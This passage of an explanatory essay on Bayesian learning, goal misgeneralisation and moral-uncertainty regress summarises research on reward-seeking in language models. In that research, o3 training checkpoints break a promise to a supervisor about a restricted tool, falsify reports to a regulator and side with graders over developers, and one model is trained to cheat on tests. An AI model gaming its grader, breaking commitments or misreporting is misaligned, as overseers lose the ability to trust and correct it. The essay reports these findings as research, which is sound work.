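*VariBAD* (Zintgraf et al., 2020) builds the belief into the agent's design. One network takes the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a mean and a variance for each of a few hidden numbers that represent the task. Another network learns to use those numbers to predict the rewards and state changes of the whole episode, including steps the agent hasn't taken yet. The numbers therefore have to capture what makes this task different from others. The part that chooses actions receives the means and variances, so the agent can act differently when it is unsure about the task.

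In one test, the agent had to find a goal at an unknown position on a small grid. It searched squares it hadn't visited, and once it found the goal, it went straight there on later attempts. As it searched, it updated its belief about where the goal was. If ten squares are equally likely at first and the agent visits four without reward, the probability of each remaining square rises from 1/10 to 1/6. An older strategy, posterior sampling, picks one possible goal at random and acts for a whole attempt as if that guess were certain, which wastes many steps.

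Like the robot in an assistance game, VariBAD's agent is uncertain about the reward, but it learns about the reward by receiving it. It is uncertain which reward function applies and cannot doubt whether that function is right.

### Shifting and unfamiliar tasks

Later experiments tested what happens when tasks change or fall outside the training set. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sequences whose source changed without warning. The networks learned to approximate exact Bayesian methods that infer when the source changed and what the new one is like. Their training had included such changes, so the result agrees with Ortega and colleagues' theory.

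In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) found a departure from the theory. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a linear formula from examples. With few formulas in training, a transformer behaved as if only those formulas existed, as the theory predicts, and did badly on new ones. Above a certain number, it behaved as if any formula were possible and did nearly as well on new formulas as the best method, although the ideal predictor for the training set would have kept to the training formulas. So what a network assumes about an unfamiliar task depends partly on the network and its training process, and a developer can't determine its prior from the list of training tasks alone.

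Language models can also pick up a task from examples in their prompt, which is called in-context learning. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a property that Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. If a model generates further examples itself and adds them to its prompt, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the model has learned nothing new about the world. Several language models violated this property. Their uncertainty also didn't shrink with more examples at the rate that Bayesian inference requires.

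*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) tests a case closer to the drafting assistant. Language models recommended flights to a user and had to infer the user's preferences from earlier choices. They improved less over several rounds than a Bayesian assistant would have. Training them to imitate a Bayesian assistant's guesses helped a lot, and this carried over to other kinds of recommendation.

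### The right behaviour for the wrong reason

Training rewards an agent for correctly guessing what the score will reward. The designers' goals affect training only through the score. As long as the score agrees with those goals, training can't favour an agent that pursues one over an agent that pursues the other.

In a well-known example, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a medical system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

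The cause is an identifiability problem like those described earlier. "Collect the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions in every training level, so no amount of that training can separate them. An ideal Bayesian learner would keep both hypotheses open, but this agent ran right. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents trained on more than 100 sequences of one or more tasks, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how they generalise.

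A developer can solve the coin problem by moving the coin around during training, so that running right no longer earns reward. That doesn't work against an agent whose goal is to do whatever earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Such an agent collects the coin wherever it is, because the grader rewards it for doing so. Each new training case that the grader scores correctly rewards this agent just as much as an agent that pursues the goal the designers intended.

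### Teaching a model what its grader likes

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this tendency reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without reward-seeking if it has learned habits that the grader happens to reward.

Researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Some versions reasoned openly about graders. One version from late in the run answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

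Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, though, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of the model wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either. The model may disbelieve it, or may recognise a test and side with the user, guessing that evaluators will reward that.

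The researchers therefore changed what the model believed through further training. For each belief, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers, set in a world where the belief was true. The documents described what graders reward but never how AI models behave, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour. Most of the beliefs were about harmless programming style choices, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or a one-line "comprehension".

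Teaching one preference at a time was misleading. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership wanted them too. Similarly, a model that learns that graders like comprehensions could conclude that users like them too, and write them to please users.

The solution was to teach two opposed preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that graders reward comprehensions while users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

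grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (rate when users want them and the grader wants loops).

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with users, and zero if it ignores both. The researchers ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with a fictional EU law that they expected to influence the model least.

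To check the method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the party it had been trained to please. They also tested a copy that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A model based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less after similar training, which fitted Redwood's view that it had learned the cheating less deeply.

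### Which side the later versions took

On average over 14 coding tests, the o3 versions increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When users, leadership and EU law conflicted with one another, the gaps between them stayed comparatively flat. So the change was specific to the grader, although the size of the change varied by test.

The more serious test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete its task without that tool. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

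| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Taught that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

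The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any of the documents, so learning that graders reward finished tasks didn't make it less honest. It already behaved as if they did, and it became far more honest when it learned that they reward honesty. The early version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty more prominent, so the difference between the two columns is more informative than either column alone. The 9% isn't reassuring, because in that condition the model was again following the grader against what it had learned about its developers.

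This is strong evidence that one training run made a model more responsive to its beliefs about grading. It doesn't show that the released o3 behaves this way, because the tested versions had no safety training and the main tests all involved coding. Højmark and colleagues add that they may have missed ways the documents favour one party, and that in some environments the models seldom recalled the facts they had been taught.

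In an early attempt to repeat the result on another model, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and the work was a course project titled *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* From one project, we can't tell whether Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to produce the effect, or whether something particular to o3's training caused it.

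### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research give a general account of such changes. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

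A simpler model in *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent reasons about reward in a share p of its runs, and those runs succeed with probability r. In its other runs, it relies on environment-specific habits and succeeds with probability h. Its average reward is p × r + (1 − p) × h. If training follows the gradient of that average, the log-odds of p rise at a rate of p(1 − p)(r − h), and the log-odds of h rise at a rate of (1 − p)h(1 − h).

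If p starts at 1%, r at 0.6 and h at 0.3, then in a single environment the rate for reward-seeking is 0.003 and the rate for habits is 0.208, about 70 times as high. The habits soon work better than reasoning about reward, and reward-seeking then starts to decline.

The outcome changes if developers spread the same training over many environments. Suppose that reasoning about reward carries over completely from one environment to another and habits don't carry over at all. Every training run then affects p, but the habits for each environment improve only during that environment's small share of the training. With r held at 0.6, these are the results after 370 units of training in total:

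| Number of environments | Share of runs that seek reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

The rarer reward-seeking is initially, the more environments it takes for it to win out. *Physics of RL* reports that its initial frequency and the number of environments needed fall roughly on a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

The example assumes that only reward-seeking carries over. But "work out what the developers want and do it" is also a general strategy, and it earns just as much reward when the grader scores correctly. The prediction about varied training therefore applies to both strategies. Which one becomes dominant could depend on how common each was before training. Another toy model, from the research group Geodesic, illustrates, among other effects, that strategies that start out more common grow faster. In the formula above, a strategy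 used in 20% of runs at the start gains log-odds about 16 times as fast as one used in 1%, if both have the same advantage over habits. Training a model before reinforcement learning to follow its developers' intentions could therefore have a large effect on the outcome.

### Reward-seeking, the intended goal or a mixture

An agent may also learn the intended goal, or pursue different goals in different situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and the degree can vary by context. For example, a model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation but think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training.

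The promise-breaking results give a rough idea of the mixture. If the model follows the grader, the leadership or neither in each run, the gap is the share of runs that follow the grader minus the share that follow the leadership. For the late version, at most 9% of runs can follow the leadership, so between 78% and 87% follow the grader. The same reasoning gives between 16% and 40% for the early version, so even early in training the model wasn't simply pursuing what its developers wanted.

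The experiment can't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value high scores for their own sake, or it might want to avoid modification so it can pursue some other goal later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. A model that wants a high score in the current episode has no obvious reason to plan beyond it, whereas a model protecting another goal does.

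To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where the explanations predict different behaviour. For example, they could teach a model that nobody grades a certain kind of task, without changing its beliefs about what the developers want. A model with the intended goal should then behave as before, while a model with mixed goals should behave differently in some runs. A reward-seeker is harder to predict, because it might still try to do what it guesses a good grader would have rewarded.

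Researchers can also intervene inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. If the model had been pursuing only the intended goal, the suppression should have made little difference.

To test the prediction about varied training, researchers could train copies of one model with the same amount of computing, some on ten kinds of task and others on 1,000, and measure the grader gap in each. A larger gap after the more varied training would support the prediction. If following users' wishes spread just as much, the gap would stay near zero, so they would also have to measure how often each copy follows users when the grader's preference is unknown. They would have to keep these tests out of training, because a reward-seeker would learn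 to pass any test that a grader scored.

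## Must something be fixed at some level?

Every learner described so far takes something as given, such as a hyperprior, a choice formula, a grader or a set of human labels. A designer can always add another level that learns this part, but the new level needs its own starting point, so the extra learning may only move the fixed part up a level. Statisticians can calculate what happens as more levels are added. Moral philosophers debate a similar regress, which begins when someone is unsure both which moral theory is true and how to act under that uncertainty.

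### A finite hierarchy is one fixed prior

Suppose the drafting assistant expects the average w among its users to be about 25 minutes, give or take 10, and expects individual users to differ from that average by about 7.5 minutes. For its first user, the two kinds of uncertainty combine into a typical error of √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5 minutes. A simpler assistant could have no upper level, just a bell-shaped prior centred on 25 minutes with a spread of 12.5. It would treat that first user in exactly the same way, whatever the user did.

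The same is true of any finite number of levels. Call the user's objective θ. Let h₁ stand for the quantities that describe the prior over θ (here, the average), h₂ for those that describe the prior over h₁, and so on up to hₙ. Then

p(θ) = ∫ … ∫ p(θ|h₁) p(h₁|h₂) … p(hₙ₋₁|hₙ) p(hₙ) dh₁ … dhₙ.

Statisticians call this step marginalisation, or integrating out the upper levels. The designer supplies every term on the right, and the result is an ordinary prior over θ that does not depend on h. The assistant therefore still starts with a prior, although adding a level changes which one.

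Uncertainty about the feedback model collapses in the same way. If the assistant gives probability P(f) to each feedback model f, then the probability of a user's whole record of choices is

P(choices | θ) = Σ P(f) × P(choices | θ, f),

which is a single feedback model for the whole record. The system described earlier came to suspect, after six identical choices, that the person always clicked the top option. That looks like a machine questioning its own assumptions, and in a useful sense it is. But its designer had settled how it would respond to six identical choices before the person made the first one.

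### What the hierarchy still contributes

For several users at once, the calculation gives a joint prior:

p(θ₁, …, θₖ) = ∫ p(θ₁|h) × … × p(θₖ|h) × p(h) dh.

Under this prior, the users' objectives are correlated. In the example, the correlation between any two users' values of w is 100/156.25 = 0.64, so the assistant learns about later users from earlier ones. After enough users, it knows the average, and its typical error for a new user falls from 12.5 minutes to 7.5. The simpler assistant, if it treats users as unrelated, starts with a typical error of 12.5 minutes for every new user.

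A hierarchy is also a compact way to write down a complicated prior. Under the two earlier hypotheses, that all users are consistent (U) or that all choose at random (M), each person is one of three kinds: always checked, always quick, or random. Eleven people can combine these kinds in 3¹¹ = 177,147 ways, and a designer could in principle list a probability for each. The hierarchy produces the whole list from a few numbers, and it rules out all but 2,049 combinations because U and M don't allow consistent and random people in the same group.

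Third, an uncertain average lets the designer commit to less. If the designer fixes the average at 25 minutes, the probability that a user's w is below 5 is only 0.4%. If the average is uncertain by 10 minutes, that probability rises to 5.5%, and the assistant recovers faster if the guess of 25 was wrong. Kemp and colleagues use this point to answer a common complaint that the success of Bayesian models depends on the modeller picking the right prior.

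Baxter considers whether learning a bias from data gets around David Hume's argument that nothing we know in advance justifies generalising from past cases to new ones. Baxter concludes that it doesn't, because someone still has to guess the hyper-bias.

### A tower with no top

If every top level is a guess, a designer might try to have no top level at all. Suppose that each level equals ρ times the level above it, plus some random noise. Let x₀ be the difference between a user's w and 25 minutes, x₁ the centre of the prior for x₀, x₂ the centre of the prior for x₁, and so on. With n levels above the user,

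x₀ = ρⁿxₙ + e₀ + ρe₁ + … + ρⁿ⁻¹eₙ₋₁,

where each e is a separate random error with a typical size of 6 minutes. The errors together give x₀ a variance of 36 × (1 − ρ²ⁿ)/(1 − ρ²), or 36n if ρ = 1.

Two designers disagree by 50 minutes about the value at the top level. The table shows how much of that disagreement reaches the user's level and how much spread the errors produce there.

| Levels above the user | Disagreement left, ρ = 0.8 | Spread, ρ = 0.8 | Disagreement left, ρ = 1 | Spread, ρ = 1 |
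|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6.0 | 50 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 50 | 19.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 50 | 26.8 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 50 | 60.0 |

With ρ = 0.8, the top level's mean is multiplied by 0.107 after passing down through 10 levels and by 0.012 after 20. Its effect on the bottom level soon becomes negligible, so an endless tower gives an ordinary prior for w, centred on 25 with a spread of 10, without anyone having to choose a top level.

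But the designer did choose the rule that links the levels, and the rule determines the result. It contains three numbers: the 0.8, the 6, and the 25 towards which it pulls every level. If the designer replaces 25 with 40, the prior centres on 40 no matter how many levels there are. If ρ is 0.9, the spread becomes 13.8. (The limit is a stationary distribution, one that a further application of the rule leaves unchanged. Chains of quantilizers raise the same question of whether the starting point matters.)

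With ρ = 1, the rule doesn't pull the levels towards any value, so the two designers still disagree by 50 minutes after 100 levels. The spread also grows without bound. In the limit there is no valid prior, and the assistant would have no reason to think a w of 5 minutes more plausible than one of 5,000.

In practice, a very tall tower of this kind makes the assistant almost ignore its prior. Suppose one piece of feedback has a typical error of 15 minutes, and the designer has fixed the top value exactly. With n levels, the assistant's estimate then gives the prior a weight of 225/(225 + 36n), which is 38% for 10 levels and 6% for 100. Ignoring the prior may be sensible, but the designer could have chosen that directly, without building 100 levels.

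Data can't show which rule is right at every level, because they never carry more information about a level than about the one below it. A designer who uses the same ρ at the third level and the three-hundredth is assuming something about levels that nobody will ever observe.

### Errors about errors

The tower above concerns uncertainty about averages. In *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, Taleb (2011) builds another from uncertainty about uncertainty. A forecaster estimates a standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically fall from the forecast. That estimate has an error rate, the error rate is an estimate with its own error rate, and so on.

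Even one extra layer of uncertainty makes extreme events much more likely. In one of Taleb's examples, outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the chance of an outcome more than 6 above the mean is about 1 in 32,000. Suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 20% lower (1.2) or 20% higher (1.8). The average chance is then about 1 in 4,700, nearly seven times as high. The two errors don't cancel, because the wider curve raises the chance far more than the narrower one lowers it.

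If each layer has a proportional error rate of a, then N layers multiply the variance by (1 + a²)ᴺ. With a = 0.2, ten layers raise the variance by about 48%, 100 layers make it about 50 times as large, and it grows without limit as more are added. But if the first error rate is 0.2 and each later one is half the one before, the variance rises by only about 5% in total, even with infinitely many layers. Taleb finds that, in general, variance becomes infinite if error rates stay constant. If they shrink, it stays finite, but extreme events are still more common than under the original bell curve.

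Which of these cases applies depends on how fast the error rates shrink, and no forecaster has measured the error rate at the hundredth layer. So the infinite variance follows from an assumption about unobservable layers, just as the earlier result depended on the value of ρ. Taleb doesn't object to stopping the regress, as long as forecasters declare where they stop and admit that they assumed that point rather than measured it. The example with one extra layer is a good reason to include at least that layer wherever rare events matter.

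### Unsure what is right, and unsure what to do about it

Marginalisation averages over the possible priors, which is itself a choice, since a cautious planner might prefer to plan for the worst one. Someone who doubts that averaging is the right response to uncertainty can't resolve that doubt by averaging. Moral philosophers have studied this problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is true.

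In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) gives the example of Susan, a doctor with one dose of a drug and three patients who have the same illness. Greg is human and the other two are chimpanzees. The whole dose would cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. If Susan splits it, Greg recovers 99% of his health and each chimpanzee recovers half. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it matters as much as human welfare.

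If the chimpanzees' welfare has no value, Susan's best option is to give Greg the whole dose, which scores 100 points against 99 for splitting it. If their welfare matters as much as Greg's, her best option is to give the chimpanzees the whole dose, which scores 200 points against 199. Susan therefore knows that splitting the dose is not the best option, but it is only 1 point short on either view, while each of the other options might be at least 100 points short. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless of her not to split the dose, and he takes such cases as evidence for metanormativism, the view that there are norms for acting under moral uncertainty.

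However, the proposed norms disagree about Susan. One is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average strength of the reasons for it across the moral theories, weighted by their probabilities. Under this norm, she should split. Another, My Favourite Option, is to choose whatever is most likely to be right, which rules out splitting because it has no chance of being right. If Susan is unsure which norm to follow, she seems to need a further norm for that, and then another.

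In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) define level 1 uncertainty as uncertainty about morality itself, and each higher level as uncertainty about how to deal with uncertainty at the level below. Unlike the assistant's levels, which concern how to learn values, these concern how to act when values are uncertain. Susan has to act today, and she can't learn which norm is correct by observing her patients further.

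### Stopping where the doubt runs out

MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone actually faces an endless regress. Being able to doubt the answer at any given level doesn't mean a person can doubt the answers at every level at once, just as any ticket in a raffle might win the only prize, but they can't all win it. Human minds are also limited, and the philosophers remark that it is tricky even to work out what uncertainty at level 4 means.

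They therefore sketch a stepwise rule. If you aren't uncertain about which moral theory is true, you follow that theory. If you are, but aren't uncertain about how to deal with such uncertainty, you follow your view about how to deal with it. Otherwise you go up another level, and continue until you reach one at which you aren't uncertain. You don't need to be certain at that level, because never having thought about the question also counts as not being uncertain.

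The stepwise rule gives nearly everyone an answer, but the answer depends on how far they happen to have thought. Two doctors might have the same moral views and both favour averaging. If one of them then reads an article about rival norms, that doctor has to move up a level under the rule and may have to choose a different treatment. MacAskill and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule gives no answer to someone who is uncertain at every level, and that it never lets people act on a theory they have considered and find very likely but not certain.

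The stepwise rule also applies to people who reject it. MacAskill and colleagues call this "strict liability", a phrase they borrow from John Broome, and argue that no theory can avoid it. Even the principle that people should deal with moral uncertainty however they see fit applies to people who disagree with that principle.

In *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, Sepielli says the regress ends in practice because people need a rule only for their conscious uncertainty, which usually stops after a level or two. Conscious uncertainty comes with a feeling of having no direction. Uncertainty can also be merely dispositional, as it is for any claim we wouldn't bet our lives on. Sepielli's uncertainty about the strings of a guitar is only dispositional, while his uncertainty about the strings of a banjo is also conscious.

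But Sepielli doesn't think this makes stopping safe. Two doctors might both be unsure whether a medicine is suitable for your child. One prescribes it despite these doubts. The other first drinks a lot of coffee, feels a rush of confidence, and then prescribes it. You would have no reason to prefer the second doctor, since the risk to your child is the same.

Sepielli concludes that higher-level rules delay recklessness without eliminating it. People who act without guidance usually follow some plausible rule without having considered the alternatives. They rarely act at random; the unsure doctor, for example, would still never prescribe turpentine. Once people have noticed several plausible rules, it is better to act on a further rule that takes all of them into account than to act on one as if the others were certainly wrong.

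This is a convincing reason to go up one more level when there is time, though each step helps less if the rules higher up mostly agree. At whichever level people stop, a rule they haven't examined stays fixed.

### Agreement further up

The regress would be harmless if the rules came to agree at higher levels. Suppose an option is worth 100 points under one moral theory and 0 under another, each with probability one half, while the alternative is worth 44 points under both. Susan is 80% confident in an averaging rule and 20% confident in a cautious rule, which takes the midpoint between the average and the lowest possible value.

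The risky option is worth 50 under the averaging rule and 25 under the cautious rule, so it beats 44 only under the averaging rule. Susan can apply both rules to her uncertainty between those two numbers. The average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 25 = 45, and the cautious value is (45 + 25)/2 = 35. She then repeats the process, with the same confidence in each rule at every step.

| Step | Value by the averaging rule | Value by the cautious rule |
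|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 45 | 35 |
| 3 | 43 | 39 |
| 4 | 42.2 | 40.6 |
| Limit | 41.7 | 41.7 |

By the third step, both rules put the risky option below 44, so Susan should choose the alternative even though she never finds out which rule is right. If the alternative were worth exactly 125/3 (about 41.7), the rules would disagree at every step, but the choice would make no difference. The gap between the rules shrinks by a factor of 0.4 with each step, much as the influence of the tower's top level shrank by a factor of 0.8.

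Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, considers a general result of this kind, which Trammell proved in 2021. It guarantees agreement under these conditions:

- At every level, the person takes only finitely many rules seriously.
- Each rule is complete, meaning that it gives a verdict on every option.
- All the rules score options on one shared numerical scale.
- Each rule compromises. When the level below gives an option several possible values, the rule's own value lies strictly between the highest and the lowest.

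Under these conditions alone, the rules may not agree until transfinite levels, which come after all the levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For the rules to agree within the numbered levels, they must also respond smoothly to small changes in value, and the same rule must be correct at every level. The example meets all these conditions.

A rule whose values never move toward those of the other rules can ruin the result, however improbable that rule is. Suppose Susan is 99% confident in averaging and 1% confident in a worst-case rule that assigns every option its lowest possible value. The worst-case rule values the risky option at 0 at every step. The averaging rule starts at 50 and loses 1% at each step, so it reaches 18.5 at step 100 and 0.3 at step 500. In the limit it reaches 0, so the rule Susan has only 1% confidence in determines the result. If she also gives a small probability to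 a best-case rule, the two extreme rules stay at 0 and 100, and the values never converge.

Tarsney objects that several well-known proposals violate the conditions. My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the moral theory one thinks most probable, doesn't compromise, and My Favourite Option doesn't seem to produce scores on a scale. An ideal reasoner should probably also take infinitely many rules seriously. Trammell's result still shows that someone can be uncertain at every level and have a definite answer, which many philosophers had thought impossible. But people who accept the answer have to be sure that every rule worth considering compromises, which is itself a claim about how to act under uncertainty.

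### A standard that applies whatever one believes

Some philosophers deny that the regress ever starts. Weatherson (2014) defends normative externalism in *Running Risks Morally*, the view that the most important norms for guiding and judging people are external to them. In *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson (2019) argues that people should live up to the correct principles and that living up to their own is not important. Weatherson adds that it can be appropriate to hold people to a standard we couldn't reasonably expect them to endorse.

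On this view, Susan should do whatever the true moral theory requires. If chimpanzees matter as much as people, she should give them the whole dose, even if she doubts that they do. Weatherson argues that moral recklessness is not a wrong. A person who tried to avoid it would be acting from a wish to do the right thing as such, which Weatherson considers an unattractive form of moral fetishism.

But Susan can't use this advice, since she doesn't know which theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues also point out that Weatherson allows people to avoid an action because it might be cowardice or free riding. They think this concedes a lot. If Susan is allowed to take account of the risk of being cowardly, she may also be unsure whether kindness matters more than honesty, and she then needs some way to act on that uncertainty.

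Tarsney accepts that at least one norm must apply whatever people believe, but puts it one level higher. The argument, somewhat simplified, runs as follows:

1. A choice is rational only if some true norm permits it and that norm applies to the person.
2. If every norm's application depends on the person's beliefs about norms, then a person who doubts the norms at one level can act only on a norm from a higher level.
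3. A reasonable person has at least a little doubt about the norms at every level.
4. It is nevertheless sometimes possible for such a person to choose rationally.

These can't all be true if every norm depends on belief as step 2 describes, so at least one norm does not. Tarsney's candidate is the enkratic principle, which requires people to act in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. Tarsney uses a precise version of it, the norm of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Susan should therefore split the dose even if she doubts that norm.

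Sepielli raises a difficulty for anyone who stops at this point. Suppose you ask an adviser what to do when you are morally uncertain, and he gives you a rule. You then tell him that you are unsure about the rule too. If he refuses to say more, it is hard to see why he answered your first question instead of telling you that morality already determines what you should do.

Tarsney replies that being rational means responding to one's beliefs about the reasons for and against each treatment. Susan's doubts about chimpanzees are about those reasons, but doubts about what rationality requires are not. This is a principled place to stop, and it gives Susan an answer she can use. It also holds a lot fixed, because averaging needs a common scale for rival moral theories, and a theory with a tiny probability can decide the outcome if the stakes are high enough under that theory.

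### What each answer leaves fixed

| Answer | What stays fixed | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop where assumptions are weak (Kemp and colleagues; Baxter) | The top prior, or the set of biases on offer | The true answer isn't among those on offer |
| Add levels without end | The rule that links each level to the next | The rule pulls towards the wrong value, or towards none |
| Stop where doubt runs out (MacAskill and colleagues; Sepielli) | The rule for going up a level, or an unexamined rule at the end | Confidence depends on how far a person has thought |
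| Seek agreement (Trammell) | A shared scale, and the demand that every rule compromises | One rule that never compromises can take over |
| Accept an external standard (Weatherson; Tarsney) | The true moral theory, or one norm for acting on beliefs about reasons | People can't tell what it requires, or it is the wrong norm |

None of these removes the fixed part, but they differ greatly in how much they fix. Kemp and colleagues recommend adding levels until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough to be innate. In their example from linguistics, a grammar explains how people analyse sentences, and universal grammar, a set of constraints common to all languages, explains how children learn a grammar. Researchers in their field seldom discuss more than three levels, though they see no reason in principle to stop there.

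This is good advice when data can correct the levels below, as in the marble model. It helps less with objectives, because a simple assumption at the top can still be badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which people choose the opposite of what they want, is about as simple as the true one. Adding fifty more levels would not let us rule it out from behaviour.

Designers can still change the top level by hand, for example by adding a missing value of w to the assistant's list. Marginalisation doesn't rule this out, because such a change isn't an update by Bayes' rule. Sometimes the data will be improbable under every hypothesis on the list, which can alert a designer to the gap. There is no such warning when an assistant has the sign of people's preferences backwards, so someone outside the system has to notice that it is giving people the drafts they don't want.

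## Can one learner accept correction at every level at once?

A person can complain that the drafting assistant keeps producing the wrong drafts, but the fault may lie at any level. The assistant may have written one bad draft, misjudged w, misread the person's choices, or corrected its misreadings in the wrong way. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski asked for a single learner that could accept correction at all these levels, with no top level exempt. Demski worked out two designs that year and found serious flaws in both.

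### Pushing the problem up a level

Demski considers three ways to give a system its values:

1. Developers write the values down. Nobody knows exactly what to write, and a system that optimises an imperfect version runs into Goodhart's law.
2. The system learns the values from people. Developers now have to specify how it learns, and a mistake there can lead it to manipulate people or to tamper with its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. Behaviour alone can't reveal what people want either, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.
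3. The system learns how to learn values. Armstrong suggests supplying it with the right prior information about people, but developers then have to specify how it gets that information, and so on upward.

Demski thinks each step up helps, because people have something useful to say about every level. But each step also requires developers to specify another loss function, and they don't have one at any level that a system could safely optimise to the limit.

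Demski's main example is a child learning to speak. Texts contain typos, teachers make mistakes, and the rules in grammar books have exceptions. Native speakers recognise correct usage more reliably than they produce it, and they can't state all the rules. Children learn the language even though nobody can define it perfectly for them, whereas a system that only imitated text would learn the typos too. Demski calls what children learn normativity, meaning how one should behave.

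In a 2021 review written with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy objected that language has no single correct usage, because journalists and novelists follow conflicting standards and grammar rules often serve a social or political purpose. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't affect the point that people can learn from teachers who are all somewhat unreliable.

In *Normativity*, Demski (2020) extends the regress beyond values. What people should do depends on their goals, their beliefs, and how to decide when they are unsure of both, and they are unsure about that too. A complete description of someone's brain wouldn't settle what they should do, because people sometimes reject their own reactions. Demski thinks people have a process for revising their opinions, and that it includes revisable opinions about which revisions are legitimate.

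### What such a learner would need

*Learning Normativity* lists several requirements, which come down to five.

| Requirement | Meaning | In the drafting example |
|---|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | Any piece of feedback may be wrong or may mean something unexpected | The person clicks "good" before reading the draft |
| No perfect loss function | No score at any level is safe to optimise fully | Counting minutes and mistakes leaves out tone |
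| Learning at all levels | The system can revise how it learns, and how it learns to learn | The person explains that choices made in a hurry say little about w |
| Sharing between levels | A lesson at one level carries over to the others | "Don't steer the person's choices" applies to writing drafts and to estimating w |
| Feedback on the whole process | People can criticise any part of the system's reasoning, including how it handles criticism | The person objects to how the assistant decides which complaints to discount |

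Demski discusses two existing techniques for handling feedback that may be wrong. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% probability that a paragraph is too long, and the person says that it probably is. With a Jeffrey update, the person names the new probability, such as 90%, and the assistant adopts it. With virtual evidence, the person gives only the strength of the evidence, such as 9 to 1, and the assistant combines it with its earlier 20% to get (0.2 × 9)/(0.2 × 9 + 0.8), or about 69%. Both techniques let later evidence overturn the comment, but virtual evidence doesn't require the person to know the right final probability.

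The assistant can't learn what the comment means from either technique. "Weird" can mean unusual or bad. Someone's feedback may be less reliable just before lunch. A learner may also decide that distinguishing fruit from vegetables isn't useful, and it should then be able to keep what it learned from labels that used those words. Demski therefore wants the system to be able to reinterpret past feedback.

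Sharing between levels matters because people can comment on only a few of them. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* points out that the higher levels would otherwise remain very uncertain. A system that is very unsure how to learn can hardly learn anything at the lower levels. Demski suggests Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a rule of thumb for every level except the lowest, though it would need to be combined with a lot of other information.

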